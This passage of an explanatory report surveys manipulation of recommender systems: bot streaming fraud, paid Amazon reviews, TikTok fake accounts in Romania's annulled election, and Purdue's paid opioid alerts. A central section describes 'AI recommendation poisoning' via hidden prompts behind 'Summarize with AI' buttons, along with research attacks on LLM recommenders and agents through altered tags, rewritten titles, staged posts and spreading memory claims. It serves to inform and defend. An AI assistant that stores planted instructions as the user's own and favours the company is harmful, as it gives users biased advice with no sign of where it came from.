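His own catalogue was far too small for this. He tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling bot plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, which agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. Smith gave the files randomly generated titles and artist names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball". The company eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of songs. Like the filler ratings in a fake profile, they made each piece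 of false data look ordinary.

By June 2019 the bots had played the AI-generated songs 88 million times, and Smith reported earnings of about $110,000 a month. In February 2024 he said the songs had been played over 4 billion times since 2019 and had earned $12 million in royalties, or about 0.3 cents per play.

### Five years of warnings

Several companies noticed the fraud early on. In March 2018 a distributor, which delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, told Smith that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of abuse. In October it passed on reports from several services and said it would remove his releases. In March 2019 one of the services told another distributor that it believed Smith had committed fraud. Smith denied the accusations each time, demanded proof and carried on.

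The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit organisation that collects and distributes songwriters' streaming royalties in the United States, stopped paying Smith in March and April 2023. When it confronted him, his representatives insisted that he had written all the songs himself. That same March, according to the US Department of Justice, he assured another distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming. The main weakness therefore lay in what happened after detection. Each company could remove Smith from its own catalogue, but a musician dropped by one distributor could sign up with the next, which apparently did not learn of the earlier warnings.

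On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for close to four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) describes Smith as the first streaming fraudster convicted in the United States, though Denmark had prosecuted one earlier. Smith also agreed to return about $8 million, less than the $10 million or more alleged in the indictment.

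The proven harm is diverted royalties. Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had no real effect on any artist or songwriter, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. Both sides could find support in the royalty formula, because it divides a loss of millions of dollars among everyone with songs on the services, and nearly all of them lose a tiny amount. From 2020 to 2023, Smith also moved $1.3 million to debit cards, largely to pay for the bots' subscriptions, and some of this money would have gone back into the royalty pools.

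Prosecutors did not allege that the bots changed anyone's recommendations. Fake plays could do so in principle, because streaming services learn from listening histories. Cooke notes that some fraudsters buy plays to make a song look popular, but Smith was trying to avoid popularity. A song with three plays a day doesn't reach any chart, and if the bots played only Smith's songs, they had too little in common with real listeners to change those listeners' recommendations much.

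### The market for fake reviews

Sellers who buy fake reviews want customers to see their products. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) describes how Amazon sellers recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups. On an average day between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. Sellers posted 568 requests per group per day, or roughly 13,000 a day in all. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

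A seller posts a photograph of the product and asks for reviewers. A shopper buys it on Amazon, leaves five stars and a detailed review, preferably with pictures, and then receives a full refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers tell the shopper which words to search for rather than sending a link, so that Amazon is less likely to notice the arrangement. The recorded search, click and purchase therefore look like ordinary shopping, and the review carries Amazon's "verified purchase" label.

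These reviewers are harder to detect than the invented accounts in most experiments on recommenders, because they are real people with real purchase histories. But bought reviews for different products come from the same small pool of reviewers, so an analysis of who reviewed what can identify those products with high accuracy, as a researcher explained to Nautilus.

Research assistants working for He and colleagues monitored the groups from October 2019 to June 2020 and identified about 1,500 products. The products already had an average rating of 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw a request for reviews, and only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. Once recruitment began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, the weekly number of reviews nearly doubled, and weekly sales rose from around 16 units to about 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's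 search results.

This kind of comparison cannot prove that the reviews caused the extra sales, because the sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. He et al. therefore used a period when Amazon temporarily changed its policy on deleting reviews, and concluded that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

Ratings and sales fell again within weeks after recruitment ended. The products' search position stopped improving but had not substantially worsened two months later, which suggests that Amazon's ranking responded to the extra sales and ratings and was slow to correct itself. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, compared with 23% for products that the researchers had not seen recruiting. But half of the deleted reviews had been online for at least 53 days, while the median recruitment campaign lasted six days. He and colleagues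 saw no sign that Amazon lowered the products' search position when it deleted the reviews, and they suggest that doing so could make the practice unprofitable.

The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers. This is evidence against a more charitable theory from economists, that an honest seller might buy a few reviews to get a good new product started, much as other sellers buy advertisements, because customers avoid products without ratings. If so, genuine customers would be satisfied and the rating would stay high. The share of one-star reviews rose most for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, which the theory should fit best. Some of those customers may have given one star because the rating was inflated and not because the product was terrible, but they too had received something worse than they expected.

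### What fake reviews cost buyers

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) used a controlled experiment to measure how much money people lose because of fake reviews. In February 2020 they asked 10,000 adults, a representative sample of the UK population, to shop on an imitation of Amazon. Participants chose a type of product (headphones, dashboard cameras or cordless vacuum cleaners) and then picked one of five products at the same price. Which?, the British consumer organisation that funded the research, had tested all the products. It had rated one of the five a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the other three in between. Participants did not see these ratings. Some received the product they had picked, so participants had a reason to choose carefully.

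The researchers assigned participants at random to six groups:

| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | Honest ratings and reviews |
| 2 | The "Don't Buy" product with an inflated rating of 4.8 stars |
| 3 | The inflated rating and fake written reviews |
| 4 | As group 3, but with clumsy fakes, such as a review of a face cream |
| 5 | As group 3, with a label showing that the platform recommended the product |
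| 6 | As group 5, with a banner warning about fake reviews |

Inflated star ratings alone made people 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose the worst product. This 55% increase implies that about one person in ten chose it when the reviews were honest. Fake written reviews added roughly another 6 points, bringing the share to more than one in five, and reduced the share who chose the best product by 3.6 points. Clumsy fakes worked about as well as careful ones, perhaps because fewer of the people shown clumsy fakes reported reading the reviews.

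The search page listed products in order of rating, so inflating a product's stars also moved it up the page. The experiment does not show how much of the 5.8 points came from people trusting the stars and how much from their choosing products near the top. Higher ratings and higher placement also occur together on real shopping sites, so the combined figure is probably more useful.

To put a monetary value on these choices, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people full and accurate information about the products and asked how much they would pay for each. Each participant names a price, then buys at a randomly drawn price only if it is no higher than the one they named. This rewards honest answers, because people who overstate what they would pay risk a bad purchase and those who understate it risk missing a good one. If people value the best headphones at $30 and the worst at $10,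 someone who chooses the worst instead of the best because of fake reviews loses $20.

People who saw both inflated stars and fake text lost an average of about 12 cents per dollar spent. Those who said they distrusted reviews still lost 8 cents, and those who trusted them lost 13. Frequent online shoppers were more affected than occasional ones. The warning banner reduced the share who chose the worst product by 23% and the overall loss by about 44%. Most of the people it influenced chose a mediocre product instead, and the share who chose the best one did not change.

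The figure of 12 cents applies when one of five similar products has fake reviews, the other reviews are honest, and the shopper has to choose one of the products. Multiplying it by Amazon's total sales would be wrong. Real shoppers can leave without buying, compare prices or return a bad vacuum cleaner, all of which would lower the cost, but they may also see several manipulated products on the same page, which could raise it.

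In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) try to estimate the effect on Amazon itself. They consider two ways fake reviews can harm buyers, by misleading them about a particular product and by making them doubt all ratings, so that they pass over good products. The researchers observed which products had purchased reviews, surveyed shoppers on how common they believe fake reviews to be, and put both into a model of how people choose. They then simulated the market under different conditions. They found that fake reviews leave consumers worse off, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and ultimately harm the platform too. Most of the loss to consumers comes from being misled into worse purchases. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how shoppers interpret ratings, but they agree with the experiment on the direction of the effect.

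### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% at the start of the month. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the result. The judges relied partly on intelligence findings, since declassified, about manipulation of social media in Georgescu's favour (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*).

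The most detailed allegations about TikTok are in the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). It describes a network of 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were much older, some created as early as 2016, and had done almost nothing until 11 November. The agency treated the lack of shared internet addresses as part of the operators' method, but one would also expect this if the accounts belonged to 25,000 separate people.

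Organisers coordinated supporters through a Telegram channel, where they supplied videos, told people which hashtags and emoji to use, and explained how to alter a copied video so that TikTok would treat it as original. Many participants were probably genuine. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that 1,183 accounts had used one campaign hashtag in all their videos, and that only 76 existed purely to promote Georgescu. The agency also alleged that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to accounts that promoted him, and that a different agency had offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

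TikTok's own account changed as its investigation went on. In a letter three days after the vote, TikTok (2024) reported that it had found no evidence of a covert influence operation in the presidential election or of foreign influence. Two days later it removed two small clusters of accounts that had been promoting two of the candidates, as its executives told European lawmakers, according to Bloomberg's *TikTok Removes Covert Network Linked to Romanian Candidate* (2024). In updates published from 6 December onwards, TikTok (2024) gave details of these and then of a much larger network. Romanian prosecutors have made a further claim, described in an investigation by VSquare. The numbers differ considerably:

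| Who reported it | Accounts | What the accounts did |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian Intelligence Service | 25,000 | Promoted Georgescu from two weeks before the vote |
| TikTok, 6 December 2024 | 78, with 1,781 followers in total | Promoted Georgescu from within Romania |
| TikTok, 17 December 2024 and 7 January 2025 | 27,217, with about three followers each | Posted comments for the nationalist party AUR and, to a smaller extent, for Georgescu |
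| Prosecutors, according to VSquare | More than 20,000, created in 2022 and 2023 | Posted over 2.1 million comments for Georgescu |

The three large networks are similar in size, and some of their accounts may be the same. But the reports differ on when the accounts were created and whom they mainly supported, so TikTok's figure does not reliably confirm the intelligence agency's. TikTok concluded that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments in its largest network, but it could not identify who had directed the work.

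### What the recommender contributed

TikTok's main feed, "For You", chooses videos for each user largely based on what that user and others have watched and reacted to. Fake accounts with three followers each can't reach many people by posting videos, but their comments can make other people's videos look more engaging. The recommender may then show those videos to more real users, which would start the feedback loop described earlier. That would explain why the network TikTok removed posted comments instead of videos, though no one has shown that the comments had this effect.

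The Romanian Intelligence Service separately alleged that TikTok had treated Georgescu's campaign posts as entertainment and shown them without restriction, while recognising his rivals' posts as political and filtering them. It also criticised TikTok for leaving up material that the electoral authorities had ordered it to remove. TikTok replied that it had classified all the presidential candidates' accounts as political, which made them subject to the same rules.

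The campaign group Global Witness independently tested TikTok's "For You" feed and found that it strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. Albert points out that malicious accounts could have produced the difference, but so could ordinary users who found Georgescu's videos more interesting. Genuine supporters following instructions on Telegram could also have produced it. To separate these explanations, someone would have to remove the fake accounts' activity from TikTok's records and calculate what the feed would have shown without it, but outsiders do not have those records.

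The effect on votes is even less certain. The intelligence agency said the coordinated campaign had secured Georgescu's first-round victory, and cited his rise in the polls. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Georgescu becoming popular for other reasons and his supporters then promoting him online. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people voted for him because of fake accounts. The court did not need one because, according to VSquare, it considered it enough that irregularities, including breaches of campaign finance rules, had denied the candidates equal opportunities.

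Sources also disagree about who was behind the campaign. Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* reports that one declassified document raised the possibility of a "state actor", and that the authorities also suspected a highly skilled digital marketing firm. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) found sharp increases in activity on both platforms before the vote, but noted a lack of concrete evidence from the intelligence agencies. An opinion piece, Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), argues that the documents prove no link between Georgescu's campaign and Russia, and that coordinating supporters on Telegram is normal in politics. This is a fair criticism of the claim about Russia, but it is weaker against the claim of manipulation because TikTok later found a paid network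 of more than 27,000 inauthentic accounts, although that network mainly supported a party.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 5 December 2024, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data relating to the election. On 17 December, it opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission is investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop people manipulating its recommender with coordinated or automated accounts, and whether it enforced its ban on paid political content. It can decide both questions without determining who should have won the election or who paid for the comments.

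In January 2026 the Commission confirmed that its inquiry was still open, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the delay "a danger to democracy", as reported in Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). On 8 October 2026 a Commission spokesman said that the Commission was requesting a large amount of information and evidence from TikTok in the same case, which it opened in 2024, and that the company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

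On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok in a separate matter. The findings, set out in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concern the way the feed repeatedly shows people similar videos, for example about sadness or body image. They do not address fake accounts or the Romanian vote. The Commission's list of enforcement actions includes these findings but no decision closing the Romanian case.

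## Hidden text and instructions that steer AI-written recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sent the visitor's AI assistant a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This method needs only one click per person, whereas bot listeners and paid reviewers must produce many false records to change a ranking. It also targets the assistant that the person will later ask for advice.

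Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. It is a form of memory poisoning, in which an outsider plants instructions or supposed facts in the information an assistant stores about its user.

### From a button to biased advice

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot keep notes between conversations, including the user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions. Most major assistants also accept links that contain a request, so that clicking the link opens the assistant with the request already filled in. The attack combines these two features:

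1. A company places such a link behind a button on its website, or in an email. The label offers a summary.
2. The link opens the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page and to remember the company as an authority on its subject.
3. The assistant treats the request as the user's own and may store the note.
4. Weeks later, the user asks for advice on that subject. The assistant reads the note along with the question and may favour the company.

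Whether the third step works depends on how the assistant decides what to remember. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that developers often give only vague rules, such as to save whatever is relevant or important, and leave the rest to the model. Some agents also summarize long conversations without distinguishing trusted from untrusted sources, so a sentence from a web page can enter memory alongside what the user said. The system later supplies that sentence to the model as trusted context. According to *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), the planted text influences every request that recalls it, for as long as the memory lasts.

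### What Microsoft found

Microsoft researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in the report's summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law, software and recipe sites. All the companies were real businesses, not hackers or scammers.

One prompt was meant to make assistants remember a health service as a source of expertise, and another to make a financial blog their first choice on cryptocurrency. Another promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site. One of the companies behind the prompts sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole sales pitches in the assistants' memory, with product features and selling points.

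The researchers traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for these buttons. Their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Website plugins can also add the buttons, so a marketing department can use the technique without knowing what prompt injection is.

These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the notes or whether any recommendation changed. It said effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, a small business fails after a biased assistant recommends putting the business's reserves into cryptocurrency.

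Laboratory tests suggest that planting a note is much easier than changing later advice. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested poisoning on memory systems that already held long, harmless conversation histories. In one of them, A-MEM, the attacker planted the note about 98% of the time, but the whole attack succeeded only about 8% of the time. When the system searches its memory, it can retrieve other notes instead of the planted one, so a long-standing user may be safer than a new one. Poisoning also appeared to make three of the systems worse at recalling the harmless history.

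Microsoft's countermeasures include filtering out known injection patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, monitoring for new attacks, and letting users view and delete what Copilot has stored. It advises people to check where a link leads before clicking and to review their assistant's saved memories periodically. For security teams, it published searches that find links to AI assistants whose pre-filled requests contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A company could evade these searches by avoiding those words. Separating instructions from content is also difficult when the instruction arrives in the box where the user normally types. Having the assistant ask the user before it stores anything from a pre-filled request would probably be more reliable.

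### Why language models add openings

The recommenders described earlier learn mainly from clicks and ratings, so an attacker needs fake profiles or paid customers. A recommender built on a language model also reads text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, distinguishes two designs. In one, the language model produces the recommendations, for example from a written account of the user's history and the candidate items. In the other, the language model supports a conventional recommender, for instance by turning product descriptions into numbers it can compare. Companies already use language models for recommendation, as Amazon does in its shopping assistant Rufus.

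This helps with new products, because the system can recommend a kettle that nobody has rated if the description fits what a customer wants. But the seller writes that description, usually supplies the pictures and some of the tags, and can change all of them without opening a fake account. If the recommender is an agent with a memory, text it reads today can affect what it recommends next month.

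### Changing the tags on films

Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, tested how much an attacker could achieve by changing only tags. Their recommender used retrieval-augmented generation. It turned each film's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and averaged the embeddings of the films a user had watched. It then retrieved the films closest to that average and reranked them. The MovieLens data covered 365 users, 3,079 films and 16,823 ratings.

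The attacker could see the recommendations but not the model, and could change one, three or five tags per film, leaving the title and genre alone. The aim was to promote obscure films and demote popular ones. To choose a tag t for film i, the attacker computed

score(t,i) = log[P(t | target group) / P(t | current group)] × s(t,i)

For an obscure film, the target group is the popular films, and P is the frequency of the tag within each group. The term s(t,i) measures how well the tag fits the film. Suppose one tag is four times as common on popular films as on obscure ones but fits this film poorly (0.5). Its score is 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69. Another tag is three times as common but fits well (0.8), so its score is 0.8 × log 3 = 0.88. The attacker picks the second tag, which also looks less suspicious.

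The main results are for popularity lift, which measures how far the recommendations favour popular films. When the system gave more weight to films that a user had rated highly, changing one tag per film reduced popularity lift from 0.931 to 0.879, or about 6%. When it gave more weight to recently watched films, the reduction was only 2%. In both cases, the tags were chosen from films similar to the one under attack. A cruder version, which drew on one pool of tags for the whole catalogue, instead raised popularity lift to as much as 1.85.

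About 70% of the films had no tags, so Nazary and colleagues proposed a defence in which a language model writes a description of every film and software extracts tags from it. The retrieval results give little support for this defence. With the extra text and recency weighting, changing one tag per film reduced popularity lift from 1.36 to 0.93, a much larger drop than before.

Promoting obscure films was harder than demoting popular ones, which limits the attack's value to an ordinary seller. Demotion requires changing the tags on someone else's product. That is conceivable on a site like MovieLens, where users write the tags, but in most shops sellers control only their own listings. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) likewise found that carefully designed changes to item text can alter recommendations, and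 called for checks on where the text comes from.

### Promoting a product without knowing the prompt

A language-model recommender also works from a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions for choosing each customer's next item. Operators keep this prompt secret, but some earlier attacks assumed that the attacker had it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, tested whether keeping it secret protects the operator.

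The attacker could see 20% of customers' interactions, much as an outsider can read public reviews. The attacker could also send the recommender a limited number of queries and open fake accounts equal to 2% of the real users. The attacker first used GPT-4o to compare what customers had bought with what they chose next, and to guess at instructions that would explain those choices. A program combined and varied the best guesses until they stopped improving. The attacker then used the best result to train a small stand-in for the shop's model.

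The attacker used the stand-in to work out which items the shop tended to recommend. GPT-4o then rewrote the target product's title in the style of those items, within limits on how much the wording and meaning could change. Finally, the attacker built a history for each fake account, starting with a popular product. A program added items from a pool that included the target, so that the history resembled a real customer's.

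The targets were five of the least popular items in each dataset. The measure of success was again the hit ratio:

| Dataset | Users | Top 10, before and after | Top 50, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 40,226 | 0.0105% → 0.0405% | 0.0317% → 0.0927% |
| Goodreads books | 6,031 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.0657% |
| Steam games | 29,876 | 0% → 0.0105% | 0.0843% → 0.1635% |

The first row shows a nearly fourfold increase from a very low starting rate. Across all 40,226 users, these rates would mean that about 16 people had a target in their top ten, up from about 4. The attacker needed around 800 fake accounts. On Goodreads, an older method that only inserted stray punctuation into titles did equally well in the top 50 without fake accounts.

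So keeping the prompt secret did not prevent promotion, but few sellers would find this attack worthwhile for a product that hardly anyone buys. It may work better for products already close to being recommended, which the experiment did not cover. Zhao and colleagues did not test any defences.

### Agents misled by their own likes

Some people now let AI agents manage their social media accounts. The agent reads the feed and likes posts on its owner's behalf, and the platform uses those likes to choose what to show next. *The Like Trap* examines whether an attacker can take over such a feed merely by publishing posts. The simulated platform in the study scored each post as

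score = sim(post, profile) × [1 + average sim(post, recent likes)]

where sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and the average covers the last five posts the agent liked.

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.8 to the owner's profile and 0.58 to the recent likes, so it scores 0.8 × 1.58 = 1.26. A planted post has a similarity of only 0.68 to the profile, so it would rank lower without any likes. But if the agent has just liked several posts very similar to the planted one (0.95), the planted post scores 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33 and ranks higher.

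The attacker therefore publishes posts in five stages. The first posts closely match the owner's profile, so the platform shows them straight away. Each later stage drifts a little further from the profile but stays close to the stage before, and likes for one stage help the next get shown. Under the study's simplifying assumptions, if ordinary posts need a similarity of σ to the profile to be considered, posts in the last stage still need at least σ / (2 − σ²), which is about 0.59 for σ = 0.8.

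The experiment used 50 user profiles, 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. In each of 400 rounds, the platform picked the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed the agent ten of them at random. The attacker knew the owner's biography but not which model ran the agent, and published all the planted posts at once.

When six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were each tested as the agent, posts from the final stage took an average of 179 to 247 rounds to first fill half the feed. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts reached the top 100, although they were too dissimilar to the profile to qualify without the likes. The agents liked 32 to 57 of those posts. A test with OpenClaw, a widely available agent program, gave similar results.

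GPT-5.4-mini liked 12–18% of the planted posts, compared with 6% of ordinary posts, but the attack also worked on GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which liked both kinds about equally often. The weakness is therefore mostly in the scoring formula. The study tested no dedicated defence, but GPT-5.4-nano was much less affected when it was instructed to prefer novelty and avoid posts like those it had already liked. A platform could try something similar by limiting how much recent likes count.

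The simulation left out other users, popularity and the age of posts. Planted posts made up about 9% of everything on the platform. On a real network, the attacker would have to compete with many more ordinary posts that match the owner's interests. In the main experiment, the planted posts were reworded versions of ordinary ones, with the same topics and claims. The results show that an attacker can steer an agent's feed, but not that the agent would then mislead its owner.

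### When agents share what they remember

Some experimental recommenders give every user and every product its own agent, which updates its memory after each interaction. A false claim can then spread to people who never came across the attacker. In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted a claim in one user's agent and then removed that agent. About 80% of the other agents that had picked up the claim still repeated it in later rounds, while the same phrases appeared in only 2% of cases without the planted claim. The 80% figure measures whether the claim survived, not whether the attack achieved its final aim, so it isn't directly comparable with the *MemoryDojo* result, even though it looks worse.

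They then tested a full attack, in which a seller rewrote one product's description and added five fake users to 100 real ones. On average, the product appeared in the top 20 for 38% of users. The system ranked only 100 candidates per user, so a random order would put any given candidate in the top 20 for 20% of users, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that contamination of this kind tends to spread quickly and then level off, and that more contact between agents generally helps it spread. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed product images and text together and got their target products into the top 20 recommendations for 73% of users on average. In *AlignPoison*, fake histories making up 1% of the training data raised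 the rate at which a target product appeared in the top ten by 43 percentage points on one Amazon dataset, though this counts only customers who had just interacted with the chosen trigger product.

### Marketing or manipulation?

Sellers have always adapted their wording to whatever ranks their products, as in search engine optimisation. Writing for a language model can be seen as the next step, with sellers who refuse losing customers to those who don't. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the rewritten title for an eyebrow pencil corrected "Water Proof" to "Waterproof" and added the pencil's weight and a claim that it was long-wearing. Shoppers are better off with the new title if those details are true, but the procedure checked only that the new title stayed close to the old one, not that the pencil was long-wearing.

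One can defend the "Summarize with AI" buttons in a similar way. The user chooses to click, can see the request in the assistant's input box, and can delete the memory afterwards. Asking an assistant to remember a website is a little like asking a reader to bookmark it.

Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that keeps showing people advertisements they never knowingly agreed to. This is the stronger argument, at least for the buttons in its report. People know when they have bookmarked a page, and they can discount an advertisement because they know who paid for it. A planted memory shapes the advice their own assistant gives them later, with no sign of where that advice came from. Even an honest, expert health service has no good claim to be the preferred source on every medical question its visitors ask.

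A reasonable test is whether the method would still work if customers could see it. A clearer product title would, but fake purchase histories would not, however good the product is. A button labelled "Summarise this page and tell my assistant to trust us" would also be fair, but few people would click on it.

Hao and colleagues asked 20 people to look for signs of manipulation in product descriptions. The participants flagged 22% of the descriptions rewritten for the attack and 19% of the originals, and rated the two about equally consistent with the facts. Anyone can read the rewritten descriptions, so they pass the test, and without the fake users they would be hard to tell from good copywriting. Automatic detection has the same difficulty. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe detectors that look for product text altered by a language model, but many honest sellers now use language models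 to improve their listings.

The buttons can also have effects the companies did not intend. Many of the websites in Microsoft's sample had comment sections or forums. If a button leads an assistant to treat a whole site as reliable, the assistant may give extra weight to whatever strangers post there, including instructions they write for it.

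## Paid opioid alerts in the Practice Fusion record system

From July 2016 to spring 2019, doctors who used free medical record software from the San Francisco company Practice Fusion saw alerts about their patients' pain. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had paid nearly $1 million for these alerts and helped to design them. Purdue thus got its message built into the software's rules, whereas sellers who want to steer a shopping assistant have to slip theirs into something the assistant reads.

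The fullest account is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in a deferred prosecution agreement. The formal charges, filed the same day (Department of Justice, 2020), include some claims that the company's admission does not cover.

### How the deal came about

Practice Fusion earned part of its revenue by building alerts for drug companies. It began talks with Purdue in autumn 2013. One early idea was to help doctors check patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but the companies did not pursue it. By March 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion promoted its software as a way to "influence provider behavior".

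Purdue wanted to sell more extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours. Its leading product was labeled only for pain that needed daily, round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment and that other treatments could not adequately control. In its sales presentation, Practice Fusion nevertheless targeted patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for Purdue.

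Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. Its staff kept these estimates out of the written proposal and planned to explain them in person. The contract, which took effect in March 2016, set aside $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for a study, which the companies included partly to make the deal look like a medical project. The contract stated that the alert would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products.

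### What the doctor saw

The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and had several steps:

1. A message encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a message suggested the Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about the severity and impact of the pain.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, a message asked for a follow-up plan.
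4. A drop-down menu listed ten options for the plan in alphabetical order. They included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. "Opioid Therapy" was another, with short-acting and extended-release versions in brackets.

Suppose a patient scores 5 for a sprained ankle in May and 4 for a toothache in July. Neither problem is chronic, but the two scores together bring up the menu, which offers extended-release opioids along with its other options.

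Practice Fusion presented the alerts as objective medical guidance, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that a dermatologist who had used the software for five years did not recall seeing one.

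### Who set the criteria, and what they left out

Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert, and Purdue's director of electronic marketing proposed changes that would make it more likely to increase prescriptions. In January 2016 the director asked for a box where doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid. A Practice Fusion sales executive then sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option, and the company's chief medical officer approved it. None of the three had experience treating pain.

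According to the charges, Purdue's marketers had a larger role and helped choose the questionnaire, the menu, the guidelines and the logic that triggered each message. The charges also quote a list of concerns from a Purdue physician, who noted that the questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids and that the project "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

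The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a new opioid guideline in March 2016, almost four months before the launch. People working on the alert at both companies read it, but they did not apply its recommendations. The alert departed from this and other guidance in several ways:

| Source | What it advised | What the alert did |
|---|---|---|
| CDC guideline | Prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain | Listed opioids on an equal footing with other treatments |
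| CDC guideline | Start with immediate-release opioids, and keep extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain | Offered extended-release opioids for milder pain and to patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Federal quality measure attached to the contract | Record a plan whenever an assessment finds pain | Asked for a plan only for chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* article | Reduce misuse with screening questionnaires, prescription databases and urine tests | Included none of these |

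The companies took most of the menu from the journal article, which warned that it was not meant as clinical instruction for treating chronic pain. Purdue asked them to add opioids to the article's list of treatments.

*Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, is more sympathetic to the companies. It notes that the menu offered various treatments besides opioids, and argues that prosecutors discounted the research the companies had cited. Most of the menu was unobjectionable, and doctors remained free to choose. But the software held each patient's prescriptions, so it could have checked whether someone had already tried an immediate-release opioid before it offered an extended-release one, which is a stronger commitment.

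### What the 230 million figure counts

Practice Fusion admitted that the alert had appeared about 230 million times by spring 2019. The charges use the same number for both the alerts and the patient visits during which an alert appeared.

An earlier count suggests that the 230 million figure refers to alerts rather than visits. By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 health care providers. At that rate, it would have appeared during roughly 145 million visits by spring 2019. One visit could trigger several alerts, so 230 million alerts is plausible, whereas 230 million visits would have required much heavier use of the software in later years. In either case, the figure does not count patients or prescriptions.

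### The effect on prescribing

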